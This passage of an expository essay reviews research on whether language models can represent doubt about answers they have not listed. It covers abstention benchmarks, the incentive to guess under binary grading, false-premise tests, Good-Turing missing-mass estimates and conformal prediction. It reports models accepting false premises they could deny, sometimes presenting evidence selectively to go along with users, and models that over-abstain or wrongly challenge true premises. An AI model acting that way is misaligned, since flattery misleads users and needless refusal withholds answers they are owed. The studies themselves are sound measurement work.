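The researchers also tested people. The 83 participants whose answers they analysed recognised unanswerable questions better than chance and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. Before the new training, all the reasoning models abstained less reliably than these people. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because they saw examples first and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". The models wrote free replies, although their prompt warned that information might be missing.

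### Why guessing pays

Models may answer too readily because the tests used to evaluate them reward it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever $p$ is above 0. Even a model with no idea of someone's birthday would score higher on average by guessing a date. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine were graded this way.

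The calculation changes if a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points. Answering is then better than abstaining only if

$$p-(1-p)\lambda>0,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

An examiner who wants a model to answer only when its credence is above a threshold $t$ should set the penalty for a wrong answer at $t/(1-t)$. This is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper lists 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) A model with a credence of 0.6 in its answer would expect to gain 0.2 points by answering if the penalty is 1, and to lose 0.6 if it is 3.

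This is an argument about incentives, not an experiment. The paper separately explains some false answers with a theorem about facts that occur only once in the training text. Results from Tsvilodub and colleagues support the argument about incentives. The team also trained models with a plain accuracy reward that counted an appropriate abstention as correct, and this alone made all four models abstain more often.

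Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the instructions for each question. This would give researchers another way to estimate a model's credence. If the model answers at a threshold of 0.5 but declines at 0.75, its behaviour is consistent with a credence between those values.

However, that credence would concern the model's best answer, not whether the question has an answer. Suppose one model assigns 0.45 to each of two solutions to a mathematics problem and 0.10 to the problem being unsolvable. Another assigns 0.05 to each solution and 0.90 to the problem being unsolvable. At a threshold of 0.75, both should reply "I don't know". An examiner could distinguish them by also accepting "this problem has no solution" as an answer, with a point if it is true and the usual penalty if it is false. Only the second model should then give that answer.

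### When caution looks like doubt

Newer models also seem to have difficulty abstaining on the right questions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tests GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, on questions that combine text and images. It scores them by the correlation between abstaining and having good reason to abstain, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached at most 0.43 and GPT-5 at most 0.33. The researchers estimated a score of about 0.83 for human experts by extrapolating from other exam results, without testing any experts.

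In one condition, a reply counted as an abstention if the model's stated confidence was at or below a set limit. On one group of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone handled 53% of the unanswerable questions and 66% of the answerable ones correctly. A system of several cooperating agents handled 91% of the unanswerable questions and 46% of the answerable ones correctly. The system abstained on 64% of all questions, compared with 27% for the model alone, so much of its apparent success on unanswerable questions came from abstaining more often overall.

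A refusal can also be a matter of style. Llama 3.1 8B had its highest recall, 95%, on questions about recent events, which many chatbots answer with a stock disclaimer about the date of their last update. The word "current" might be enough to trigger it. An experimenter could check this by asking for the current capital of Australia. If the model adds the same disclaimer, the disclaimer is weak evidence of its credence that the answer has changed.

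Direct answers are just as ambiguous, since a model may give a problem a low probability of having a solution and still guess because training rewarded guessing. A better test would start with problems the model can solve and delete one necessary number from each. The experimenter would state the penalty for a wrong answer and ask the model for the probability that the problem has a solution. If that probability were high for the complete problems and low for the altered ones, neither general caution nor a habit of guessing could explain the difference.

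## Questions that rest on a false premise

Sydney has never been the capital of Australia, so any date given in answer to "In which year did Sydney become the capital of Australia?" is wrong, and the right response is to reject the question. Models often answer such questions even if they deny the premise when asked about it directly. Prompting them to look for false premises makes them reject more false premises, but usually more true ones as well.

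### An option set with no correct answer

A question about a year has an option set even though it doesn't print one, namely all the years. Let $p_y$ be a model's credence that Sydney became the capital in year $y$. If a city can become the capital only once, these credences add up to the model's credence in the premise, so its residual credence is

$$r=1-\sum_y p_y=1-P(\text{premise}).$$

When a question rests on a false premise, the unlisted alternative is that the premise is false. A model's credence in that alternative is easier to study than its credence in an unlisted disease, because an experimenter can ask about the premise directly, for example "Has Sydney ever been the capital of Australia?"

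As in a forced choice, an answer such as "1901" may only be the model's best guess assuming the premise is true, so the model could still have a high residual credence.

### Invented questions and real ones

Kirichenko and colleagues included questions with false premises in AbstentionBench. Researchers had already built several datasets of such questions. For *Won't Get Fooled Again*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) had twenty people write questions with obvious errors, such as one about the most common colour of human wings. The resulting dataset, FalseQA, contains 2,365 of them. The writers then changed each question as little as possible to make its premise true, so a request for a list of software developed by Edison became one for software developed by Bill Gates. Experimenters can use these pairs to check that a model isn't just reacting to odd topics.

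Hu and colleagues found that models could learn to reject these premises from a few hundred examples. After training that also included ordinary questions, a model recognised 86.7% of the false premises and rebutted only 1.4% of ordinary questions. The 1.4% figure is less impressive than it looks, because ordinary questions differ from FalseQA's strange questions in many ways besides the truth of their premises.

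For *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected questions that people had asked on an online forum and found false presuppositions in 25% of them. These errors are harder to spot because the people asking usually believed them. Systems at the time could identify a question's presuppositions moderately well but struggled to judge whether they were true. *FreshLLMs* (2023) reports that, without a search engine, models of all sizes up to 540 billion parameters did poorly on the false-premise questions in *FreshQA*, a test of up-to-date knowledge.

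### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer models still leave many false claims unchallenged. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models on about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. Each claim was worded in five ways, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article that supports the claim with citations. A language model judged whether each reply agreed with the claim. The table gives averages over the five wordings, first with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, then with it on or at medium.

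| Model | False claims challenged, little or no reasoning | With reasoning | True claims supported, little or no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% | 58.1% | 64.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 54.7% | 67.2% | 76.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 80.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% | 68.3% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 82.8% |
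| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 73.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

Reasoning helped every model challenge false claims, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models abstained less. The two results are compatible because reasoning also made the models take sides more often, which helps when a claim is false but hurts when a neutral reply is right. With reasoning, GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy on partly true claims fell from 25.7% to 7.9%.

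When the wording was most insistent, models left 37% to 70% of false claims unchallenged, even with reasoning enabled. Some of these failures are weak evidence about credence, since a model can write a one-sided article on request without accepting its thesis.

In mathematics, the false premise can be the theorem that a user wants proved. *BrokenMath* (2025) contains competition theorems that were altered to be false but plausible. A language model made the changes, and an expert checked them. Models were more likely to accept a false theorem when they struggled to solve the original problem, which suggests that lack of ability explains part of the failure. They also accepted false premises more often in proofs than in problems with a final answer.

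*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) instead removes a necessary condition from school and competition problems. Reasoning models wrote at length without identifying the missing condition, much like the models that Liu and colleagues interrupted. But removing a condition usually leaves several answers possible, so these problems test abstention more than the rejection of a false premise.

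*Cancer-Myth* (2025) tests models on patient questions that contain false assumptions, such as that no treatment exists or that a side effect is inevitable. No leading model of the time corrected the false assumption in more than 30% of the questions. GPT-4-Turbo gave the most factual and helpful medical answers but still did not reliably correct the patients' assumptions. Language models wrote the questions to be difficult for other models, so the correction rate on ordinary patient questions is probably higher.

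Results on nonsense prompts suggest that some developers have made progress. BullshitBench uses prompts with nonsensical premises, and a panel of three models sorts the replies into clear pushback, partial challenge and accepted nonsense (Steel.dev, *Specialized agent benchmark*). According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every developer accepted at least half of the prompts until late 2025, when new Claude models began to push back on more than 70%. In May 2026, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2* reported that GPT-5.5's chat version pushed back clearly on 34 of 100 prompts and partly on another 39. These figures cover only nonsense prompts, so a model that challenged everything would also score well.

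In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a small model that runs on users' devices answered 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions as if the premise were true, and declined only 0.7% of 150 sound questions. Its size doesn't explain the first result, because the rates for comparable models from the Gemma, Llama and Ministral families were 43 to 62 percentage points lower.

### Asking about the premise directly

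A model that compares the size of tiger eggs and chicken eggs may not know that tigers don't lay eggs. Hu and colleagues tested this in a pilot by also asking models whether tigers lay eggs. GPT-3 had answered that tiger eggs are larger, but it denied that tigers lay eggs, and three other large models showed the same inconsistency. A smaller model, MACAW, said "yes" to both questions, so missing knowledge better explains its answers. The pilot gives examples but no rates.

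*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) measured both on a larger scale, using the positions of four German parties on 38 political claims. The researchers asked models directly whether a party held a position. They also asked loaded questions, such as whether voters had discovered that the Christian Democrats want to replace the euro with a German currency, which the party does not want. Human annotators read the replies to the loaded questions. The last two columns leave out replies that neither clearly accepted nor rejected the premise.

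| Model | True position confirmed, asked directly | False position denied, asked directly | False position rejected in a loaded question | False position accepted in a loaded question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.7% | 50.2% | 20.7% | 31.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 43.1% | 10.4% | 64.1% |

All three models rejected a false position less often in a loaded question than when asked about it directly. Llama's direct answers were close to chance, so its failures may come from missing information. GPT-4o clearly had the correct information about many of the positions, but even where it answered all six direct questions correctly, it rejected the premise in all three attempts for only 52.7% of the loaded questions.

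If a model reliably denies a claim when asked about it directly, but accepts the same claim inside a question, it has the information and isn't using it. A model without the information should do badly on both questions, so the gap points to compliance with the question. Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models imitate people's reluctance to contradict each other. GPT-4o and Mistral were also much better at confirming true positions than at denying false ones, which fits this explanation.

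In a smaller experiment, Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested an Italian model, Minerva-7B, on 25 facts, varying only the wording of the prompts. The model accepted the falsehood on 18 facts when a question presupposed it and asked about something else, but on only one to four when the prompt stated it and then asked for the truth.

Another test covered 25 cases in which the model gave the false answer although the right one was still prominent in its activations. Removing the part of the activations associated with the false word restored the right answer in 11 cases, while removing a random part restored it in none. This suggests that the model contained the information needed to answer correctly in at least those 11 cases.

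A model that goes along with a false premise may have noticed the error, or may never have checked. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies in which two reasoning models supported a false claim. The models expressed uncertainty in their reasoning in 57% of cases. In 43%, they presented evidence selectively or misrepresented facts, which looks more like going along with the user than failing to check.

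*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) found a similar gap between recognition and behaviour in mathematics and code. It used questions with no valid answer, such as a request for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. In 11 models, a single measurement of the activations before the reply gave an impossible question a higher score than an answerable one about 94% of the time. The models could still answer that the cotangent is 0. Strengthening this signal made some models more likely to point out the problem, so the signal can affect the reply even though it often doesn't.

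### When a direct denial is weak evidence

A model that denies a false claim may deny most claims. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, had models judge presuppositions one at a time. On the cancer questions, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of the false presuppositions but also 67% of the true ones, so a direct denial there is poor evidence that the model knew the claim was false.

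Gemini did better on Syn-QA², a set of questions in which researchers created false premises by swapping names in database facts. When asked about the premises directly, it rejected 92% of the false ones and 26% of the true ones. When it answered the full questions, it clearly corrected 76% of the false premises and wrongly corrected 8% of the true ones. The difference between the two rates was almost the same in both formats (66 and 68 percentage points). Gemini therefore distinguished true from false premises about equally well inside a question, but needed more evidence before it objected. Lachenmaier and colleagues did not analyse loaded questions with true premises, so the gap they found could have a similar cause.

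For errors that real users make, missing knowledge probably matters more. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 CREPE questions, half of them with false premises. Asked directly whether the premises were sound, the models mostly affirmed them. The best model scored a sound question above a false-premise one only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Direct questions therefore revealed little knowledge of which premises were false, though probes of the models' activations did somewhat better, at up to 78%.

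### Rejecting premises that are true

Telling a model to look for false premises is the easiest way to make it reject more of them. Wagner added an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering. Llama 3.1 8B explicitly challenged no premises without the instruction, but with it challenged 74% of the false ones and 57% of the sound ones. Qwen2.5-7B, given the instruction, challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones, so its objections did not distinguish between the two.

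Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off in larger and smaller models and on four datasets. The table gives Gemini 3 Flash's results on Syn-QA² without supporting documents. Gemini 3 Flash also graded the replies. The last column is calculated for the case where 13% of questions have a false premise, the share the researchers found in 100 real user questions.

| Method | False premises clearly corrected | True premises wrongly corrected | Chance that a corrected premise is false |
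|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 76% | 8% | 59% |
| Instruction to look for false premises | 95% | 29% | 33% |
| Separate step to identify false premises | 88% | 45% | 23% |
| Each premise extracted and checked | 93% | 26% | 35% |
| Prompt tuned on false-premise questions | 95% | 34% | 29% |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 94% | 28% | 33% |

Most of Gemini's corrections would be justified if it were given only the question, but most would be mistaken with any of the other methods, because true premises are much more common than false ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that asking the question without special instructions works best overall.

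That conclusion treats both errors as equally harmful. The prompt tuned on both kinds would correct about 2 more false premises per 100 questions than the question alone, but it would also make about 17 more wrong corrections. It would be worth using only if missing a false premise were more than seven times as harmful as challenging a true one. Missing one might be that harmful when a cancer patient wrongly believes that no treatment exists.

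The trade-off is not inevitable. In the study by Sathyanathan and colleagues, reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash better on both true and false claims, although it made Qwen3 8B worse on true ones. Wagner got a better balance by giving the instruction only when a probe of Llama's activations indicated a problem. The model then challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound ones. Giving the instruction on the same number of randomly chosen questions produced rates of 26% and 20%, so the probe helped identify which premises were false.

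### From a rejection to a credence

A rejection has no probability attached. It shows at most that the model considered the premise likely enough to be false to object, and that threshold depends on the prompt. When Wagner changed the instructions, Qwen2.5-7B went from challenging no false premises to challenging 76% of them, although its knowledge of the premises was the same. It challenged sound premises just as often, so neither rate is evidence of residual credence.

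Wagner also obtained a graded score by asking the models whether the premises were sound. Qwen2.5-7B's average soundness score was 0.93 on sound questions and 0.84 on false-premise ones. If these scores are read as credences, the residual is 0.07 and 0.16. A model that objected only when its doubt exceeded 0.5 would accept nearly all of these questions, even though its average doubt more than doubled when the premise was false. The probability of the model's own answer would not reveal this doubt, because the models answered both kinds of question with almost the same confidence.

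A model gives better evidence of residual credence when it rejects false premises much more often than true ones, as Gemini 3 Flash does (76% versus 8%). But this kind of residual credence requires little, because a model can reject a false premise by recalling a fact that contradicts it, without suspecting that there is an answer it hasn't thought of.

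## Estimating the probability of answers a model has not given

An open question comes without a list of answers, but an experimenter can build one by asking a model the same question many times. This list may also be incomplete. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's and published in 1953, uses the answers so far to estimate the probability that the next one will be new. It usefully measures how much a model's answers vary, but it can be 0 even when every answer on the list is wrong.

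### Counting the answers that appear once

Suppose an experimenter asks a model 20 times for the likeliest cause of a patient's tiredness. The model answers "iron deficiency" 12 times and "hypothyroidism" 5 times. "Sleep apnoea", "coeliac disease" and "an underactive thyroid" appear once each. The missing mass is the total probability of all the answers that the model could give but has not given in these draws. If $p(u)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $u$ on any one draw, the missing mass is

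$$M=\sum_{u\ \text{not yet drawn}} p(u).$$

The experimenter doesn't know these probabilities. The Good-Turing estimate replaces their sum with the share of draws whose answer appeared exactly once,

$$\hat M=\frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of draws and $f_1$ is the number of answers that appeared once. Here it is 3/20, or 0.15.

This works because each draw can be treated as if it had come last. If its answer doesn't appear among the other 19, it would have been new. The share of draws that would have been new is $f_1/n$. That share estimates the missing mass after 19 draws, not 20, so on average it is too high, by at most $1/n$, or 0.05 in this example.

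The estimate also depends on which answers count as the same. "Hypothyroidism" and "an underactive thyroid" are one condition, so grouping them leaves two answers that appeared once and lowers the estimate to 0.10. If instead two of the answers that appeared once had been paraphrases of each other, grouping them would have left one such answer, for an estimate of 0.05. Failing to group paraphrases can cause much larger errors. If the model had worded "iron deficiency" differently all 12 times and a program had counted each wording as a separate answer, the estimate would have been 15/20, or 0.75.

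The draws must also be independent and use the same settings. A lower temperature usually shrinks the missing mass, so an estimate of 0.10 describes the model's answers to one prompt at one temperature.

### How accurate the estimate is after 20 draws

Kalai and colleagues state a guarantee that holds for any distribution of answers. With a probability of at least $1-\gamma$,

$$|M-\hat M|\le \frac{1}{n}+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

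For 20 draws and 95% confidence ($\gamma=0.05$), the limit is 1.18. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1, so they can never differ by more than 1, and the limit rules out no possible difference. Lowering the limit to 0.1 would take about 2,600 draws.

The limit is loose because it must cover every possible distribution. Its proof also bounds the random variation in the missing mass and in the estimate separately, then adds the two limits as if both errors were large and in opposite directions. Typical errors are much smaller. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, showed that even for the least favourable distribution, the average squared error is at most about $0.618/n$ when $n$ is large. For 20 draws, this is a typical error of about 0.18.

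They also give an approximation for the average squared error under a particular distribution,

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{2f_2}{n}+\frac{f_1}{n}\left(1-\frac{f_1}{n}\right)\right],$$

where $f_2$ is the number of answers that appeared exactly twice, and both counts stand for their averages over many samples. Using the counts from the tiredness example after grouping ($f_1=2$ and $f_2=0$) gives a typical error of about 0.07 for the estimate of 0.10. This is only a rough guide with so few draws, but it suggests that a single paraphrase, which moved the estimate by 0.05, can matter almost as much as chance.

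### Facts missing from the training data

The Good-Turing estimate also appears in a theorem about why language models make false statements, but there it estimates the probability of facts missing from the training data rather than the probability of answers the model hasn't given. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) considers arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which a model can't work out from other facts. It defines a hallucination as a plausible but false statement of this kind.

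In their simplified setting, a model learns from $n$ documents from the same source. Each document contains at most one such fact, and all the facts are true. The missing mass is the probability that the next document from the source contains a fact absent from the training data. The estimate of the missing mass is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by $n$.

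Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, the same probability in the source. Such a model has to give unseen statements about as much total probability as the source does. But it can't tell which of them are true, and false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. For at least 99% of training sets, the result is

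$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ \hat M-\text{miscalibration}-300\,\frac{F}{H}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n},$$

where $F$ is the number of true statements of this kind and $H$ is the number of false ones. This version assumes that all unseen statements look equally likely to be true.

Suppose there are a million documents, 20% of them contain facts that appear only once, and false statements outnumber true ones by a million to one. A perfectly calibrated model would then hallucinate in at least 19.3% of its statements. A model could avoid this by only repeating facts from its training data, but it would then be miscalibrated by roughly the missing mass. Kalai and Vempala point out that most books and articles are probably mentioned many times in the training data, so invented references must have a cause that the theorem doesn't cover.

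Their 2024 theorem has no questions and no way to abstain. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues adds both. Each question has one right answer, chosen at random from the possible ones, and the training data contains either that answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate, $sr$, is the number of questions that appear exactly once with a real answer, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. "I don't know" is never an error. For a model that has only learned to predict text, the error rate has a probability of at least 99% of satisfying

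$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ sr-\frac{2}{K}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta,$$

where $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has and $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration. For birthdays, $K$ is 364. With a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration, the error rate is at least 19% for a billion training examples, but only about 8% for a million.

Adding "I don't know" therefore does not remove the errors. A model could avoid these errors by abstaining on every question it had not seen answered, but the source contains real answers to some of those questions. The model would give these answers no probability, so its $\delta$ would be about as large as the singleton rate, and the theorem would no longer require any errors. Learning to predict text thus rewards a model for abstaining about as often as the text does, rather than whenever it lacks the answer. Later training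 can change this, though the usual way of grading tests rewards guessing.

These theorems don't give the missing mass for any one question. A model that never learned someone's birthday might give a different date each time or always the same wrong one. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass from these three draws is 3/3, or 1, which correctly suggests that the model has no consistent answer.

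### A symbol for everything else

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers designed to include the right one in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. If a model's samples often lack the right answer, no selection from them can reach that share. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) solves this by allowing the set to include a symbol, EE, for "everything else". A set with EE always counts as containing the right answer, so the paper's method, CPQ, is built to include EE as rarely as possible.

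CPQ first samples answers one at a time and groups those with the same meaning. After $t$ draws, it estimates that one more draw would reduce the missing mass by $2f_2/t^2$, and it stops when this gain is too small to justify another draw. In the tiredness example, no answer appeared exactly twice, so the estimated gain is 0, although two answers had appeared only once. The estimate is evidently rough for small samples.

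It then scores each possible member of the set, and those with lower scores enter first. An answer in the sample scores 1 minus its estimated probability. EE scores 2 minus the estimated missing mass, which is 1.90 in the tiredness example after grouping. EE enters last because sampled answers score at most 1 and EE scores at least 1. A separate group of questions with known answers determines the highest score allowed in the set.

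Noorani and colleagues tested CPQ with Llama 3 8B on questions about shapes and dates, and with Mixtral 8×7B on arithmetic questions. They compared it with two earlier methods, CLM and SCOPE-Gen, to which they added EE. In each comparison, CPQ used the same average number of draws as the other method. The table shows how often the sets counted as correct and how often they included EE, averaged over 50 random divisions of the questions.

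| Task and target | Method | Contained the right answer or EE | Contained EE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, 60% | CLM | 58% | 40% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 68% | 38% |
| | CPQ | 61% | 7% |
| Arithmetic, 95% | CLM | 93% | 70% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 93% | 61% |
| | CPQ | 95% | 16% |
| Dates, 70% | CLM | 68% | 32% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 78% | 51% |
| | CPQ | 71% | 25% |

CPQ met all three targets, and its sets included EE much less often on shapes and arithmetic. Its advantage over CLM on dates was small. But a set without EE can still lack the right answer. On the shape questions, 39% of CPQ's sets contained neither the right answer nor EE, which the target of 60% allows.

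The known answers are essential because a model's distribution of answers can differ from the distribution of right answers. Noorani and colleagues derive the scores by assuming that these distributions are the same, in which case the missing mass is also the chance that the right answer has not appeared. The guarantee doesn't depend on this assumption, but it holds only on average over many questions. If a model gives the same wrong answer on every draw, the estimated missing mass is 0 and EE gets the highest score, 2. CPQ would then add EE to that question's set only if the limit were high enough to add it to every set.

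### Correcting entropy for unseen answers

Another way to measure a model's uncertainty is semantic entropy, which is higher when its answers are spread over more meanings. If $\hat p_i$ is the share of draws with meaning $i$, the usual estimate is

$$-\sum_i \hat p_i\ln\hat p_i.$$

In the tiredness example, the shares after grouping are 0.60, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05, and the entropy is 0.97. This estimate tends to be too low in small samples because it gives unobserved meanings zero probability.

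To correct it, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, first estimate how many meanings exist. If $k$ meanings appeared in the sample, the Good-Turing version of this number is

$$\frac{kn}{n-f_1},$$

which is 4×20/18, or 4.4, in the example. They use the larger of this number and a second estimate based on how strongly the answers imply one another. They then scale down the observed shares to make room for unseen meanings, and give more weight to rare meanings that the sample could easily have missed. If the Good-Turing number is the larger one, the corrected entropy in the example is 1.15.

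McCabe and colleagues tested the correction on five open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. They estimated the entropy from ten answers and compared the result with an estimate based on 100 answers and the model's own probabilities. The corrected estimate had the smallest average squared error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The correction reduced the error by about a third on HotpotQA and by more than half on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers. The test compares estimates with the model's own spread of answers, so it doesn't show whether the unseen answers are right.

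The estimated number of meanings was also among the best of the tested methods at identifying wrong answers, which makes sense if models give more varied answers when they lack knowledge. *Mind the Unseen Mass*, by Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), develops a related measure for use with only a few samples. The measure combines the Good-Turing estimate with a measure of similarity between answers, and adjusts the combination according to how much of the distribution the sample seems to cover.

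Even a perfectly corrected entropy wouldn't estimate residual credence. If a model gave each of two answers in 10 of 20 draws, the entropy would be 0.69, but the estimated missing mass would be 0. The uncertainty would be about which listed answer is right, as with the "uncertain" share that Porcedda inferred for Jev.

### Whether further sampling would find anything new

An experimenter may also want to know how many more ideas a model could produce. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, estimate this for short pieces of prompt text that help a model recognise a concept such as concise wording. They collect these pieces from the web, from a language model's suggestions and from prompts that another program has optimised. If new samples mostly repeat earlier ones, they conclude that few pieces remain to be found.

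Their estimate of the total number comes from ecology, where researchers use repeated sightings to judge how many species they have missed. If $S$ different pieces have appeared so far, the estimated total is

$$S+\frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2(f_2+1)}.$$

If 40 different pieces have appeared, 12 of them once and 5 of them twice, the estimated total is 51, so about 11 are still missing. This estimate tends to be too low. To predict how much better the prompt could become, Spangher and colleagues fit a curve to the improvement from the pieces found so far and extend it to the estimated total. Predictions made partway through a search were off by about 5%.

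The number of missing pieces does not determine their total probability. Eleven missing pieces might together have a probability of 0.01 or 0.20 on the next draw. The estimate also applies only to the sources used. Asking the model in another way, or searching another part of the web, could produce pieces that the original sources never would. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also acknowledge that the draws are not fully independent, because each source returns its pieces in batches.

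### A new answer need not be the right one

The same limit applies to the Good-Turing estimate for a single question. It gives the chance that the model's next answer will be new, not the chance that the right answer is missing from the list. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time, so the right answer, 1, was not on the list. The estimated missing mass is still at most 0.1, and it is 0 if both numbers appeared more than once.

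An estimate of 0 doesn't prove that the model would never give another answer. If other answers had a total probability of 0.14 on each draw, 20 draws would still all give the usual answer about 5% of the time. More draws would reduce this uncertainty, but they wouldn't help if the model always gave the same wrong answer.

A high missing mass can be equally misleading in the other direction. "Name a city in Australia" has many right answers, so a model might name 20 different cities in 20 draws without making a mistake, and the estimated missing mass would be 1. Even when a question has only one right answer, the model may already have given it 12 times while widely varying wrong answers raise the estimate.

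If the probability of each answer were the model's credence in it, the missing mass would equal the model's residual credence when the sampled answers are the options. Unlike the residual implied by separate yes-or-no questions, this estimate can never be negative. But Keeling and Street's objection applies here too, since the frequencies depend on the temperature. The model also never assesses the list, because it only answers one question 20 times and the experimenter counts the results.

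Showing a model a list of its own sampled answers would test whether it responds when the right answer is missing. An experimenter could sample 20 answers to each of many questions with a single right answer, then ask the model in a new conversation for the probability that none of the listed answers is right. Ren and colleagues' score uses a version of this second step, the probability of "none of the above" after a model has seen its own answers. The most informative questions would be those where the model gave the same wrong answer every time, because the Good-Turing estimate for them is 0. If the model still gave a higher probability that the list was wrong for these lists than for lists that included the right answer, seeing the list would have led it to express doubt that the samples did not show.

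## Possibilities for which a model has no concept

Repeated sampling can uncover an answer that a model rarely gives, but not one for which it has no concept, as the physicist of 1860 had none for nuclear fusion. Such a model can still give credence to "something I have not thought of", because those words make sense whatever the missing possibility turns out to be, but it can't give credence to that possibility specifically. The closest experiments use invented names and show that a model's activations differ between familiar and unfamiliar names, but an unfamiliar name is much easier to detect than a missing concept.

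### Credence in a description and credence in a state

Suppose the physicist gives a probability of 0.1 to "neither burning nor contraction makes the Sun shine". She understands the sentence, so it is clear what her credence is about. She has no credence, not even 0, in "hydrogen nuclei fuse in the Sun's core", because she cannot entertain the idea. She can refer to fusion indirectly, as "whatever makes the Sun shine", but that phrase would fit any answer equally well.

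A language model can give a phrase some probability without having any credence in the possibility it describes. Models give every string of tokens some probability, however small, so one trained only on texts from before 1860 would give a non-zero probability to the words "nuclear fusion", as it would to a nonsense phrase like "nuclear custard". Because the model has no concept of nuclear fusion, the probability it gives those words isn't a credence in any proposition about fusion.

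### Why evidence does not settle the catch-all

The physicist's credence in "something else" raises a problem of its own. Suppose she gives contraction a prior probability of 0.6, burning 0.3 and the catch-all 0.1. She then learns of geological evidence that the Earth is very old. To update, she needs the likelihood of the evidence under each hypothesis, meaning how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. She puts this at 0.2 for contraction and 0.1 for burning. The catch-all makes no definite prediction, so its likelihood is an unknown number $x$, and its new probability is

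$$\frac{0.1x}{0.6\times 0.2+0.3\times 0.1+0.1x}=\frac{0.1x}{0.15+0.1x}.$$

The table shows how the result depends on $x$.

| Likelihood under the catch-all ($x$) | Contraction | Burning | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1/6 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

The evidence makes contraction four times as probable as burning in every row, but the final probability of the catch-all could be anywhere from 0 to 0.40. That probability rises only if $x$ is above 1/6, the average likelihood under the two listed theories.

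More evidence can make the problem worse. After the single finding, the catch-all has a probability of 0.09 if $x$ is 0.15, and 0.17 if $x$ is 0.30. After five independent findings with the same likelihoods, these probabilities become 0.04 and 0.55. Two physicists who differ slightly about $x$ would disagree more about the catch-all as the findings came in.

In principle, $x$ is an average of the likelihoods under all the unlisted hypotheses, weighted by how probable each would be if none of the listed ones were true. Someone who can name the unlisted hypotheses can estimate this average. For example, a doctor whose list omits three known diseases can work out how well each would explain the symptoms. The physicist can't name any of the unlisted hypotheses, and so has no likelihoods to average.

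In his 1970 essay *Scientific Inference*, the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed handling this difficulty by leaving the catch-all without a numerical probability and comparing the definite hypotheses on the assumption that one of them is true. In the example, this gives 0.80 for contraction and 0.20 for burning, for any value of $x$. The method is sound for comparing the two theories but, like a forced choice, it leaves out the probability that neither is true.

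### What past failures can contribute

One reply is that the physicist can set the catch-all's prior from experience, without knowing what the present list lacks. If 2 out of 20 earlier lists of explanations in similar fields turned out to lack the right one, a prior of 0.1 would be reasonable.

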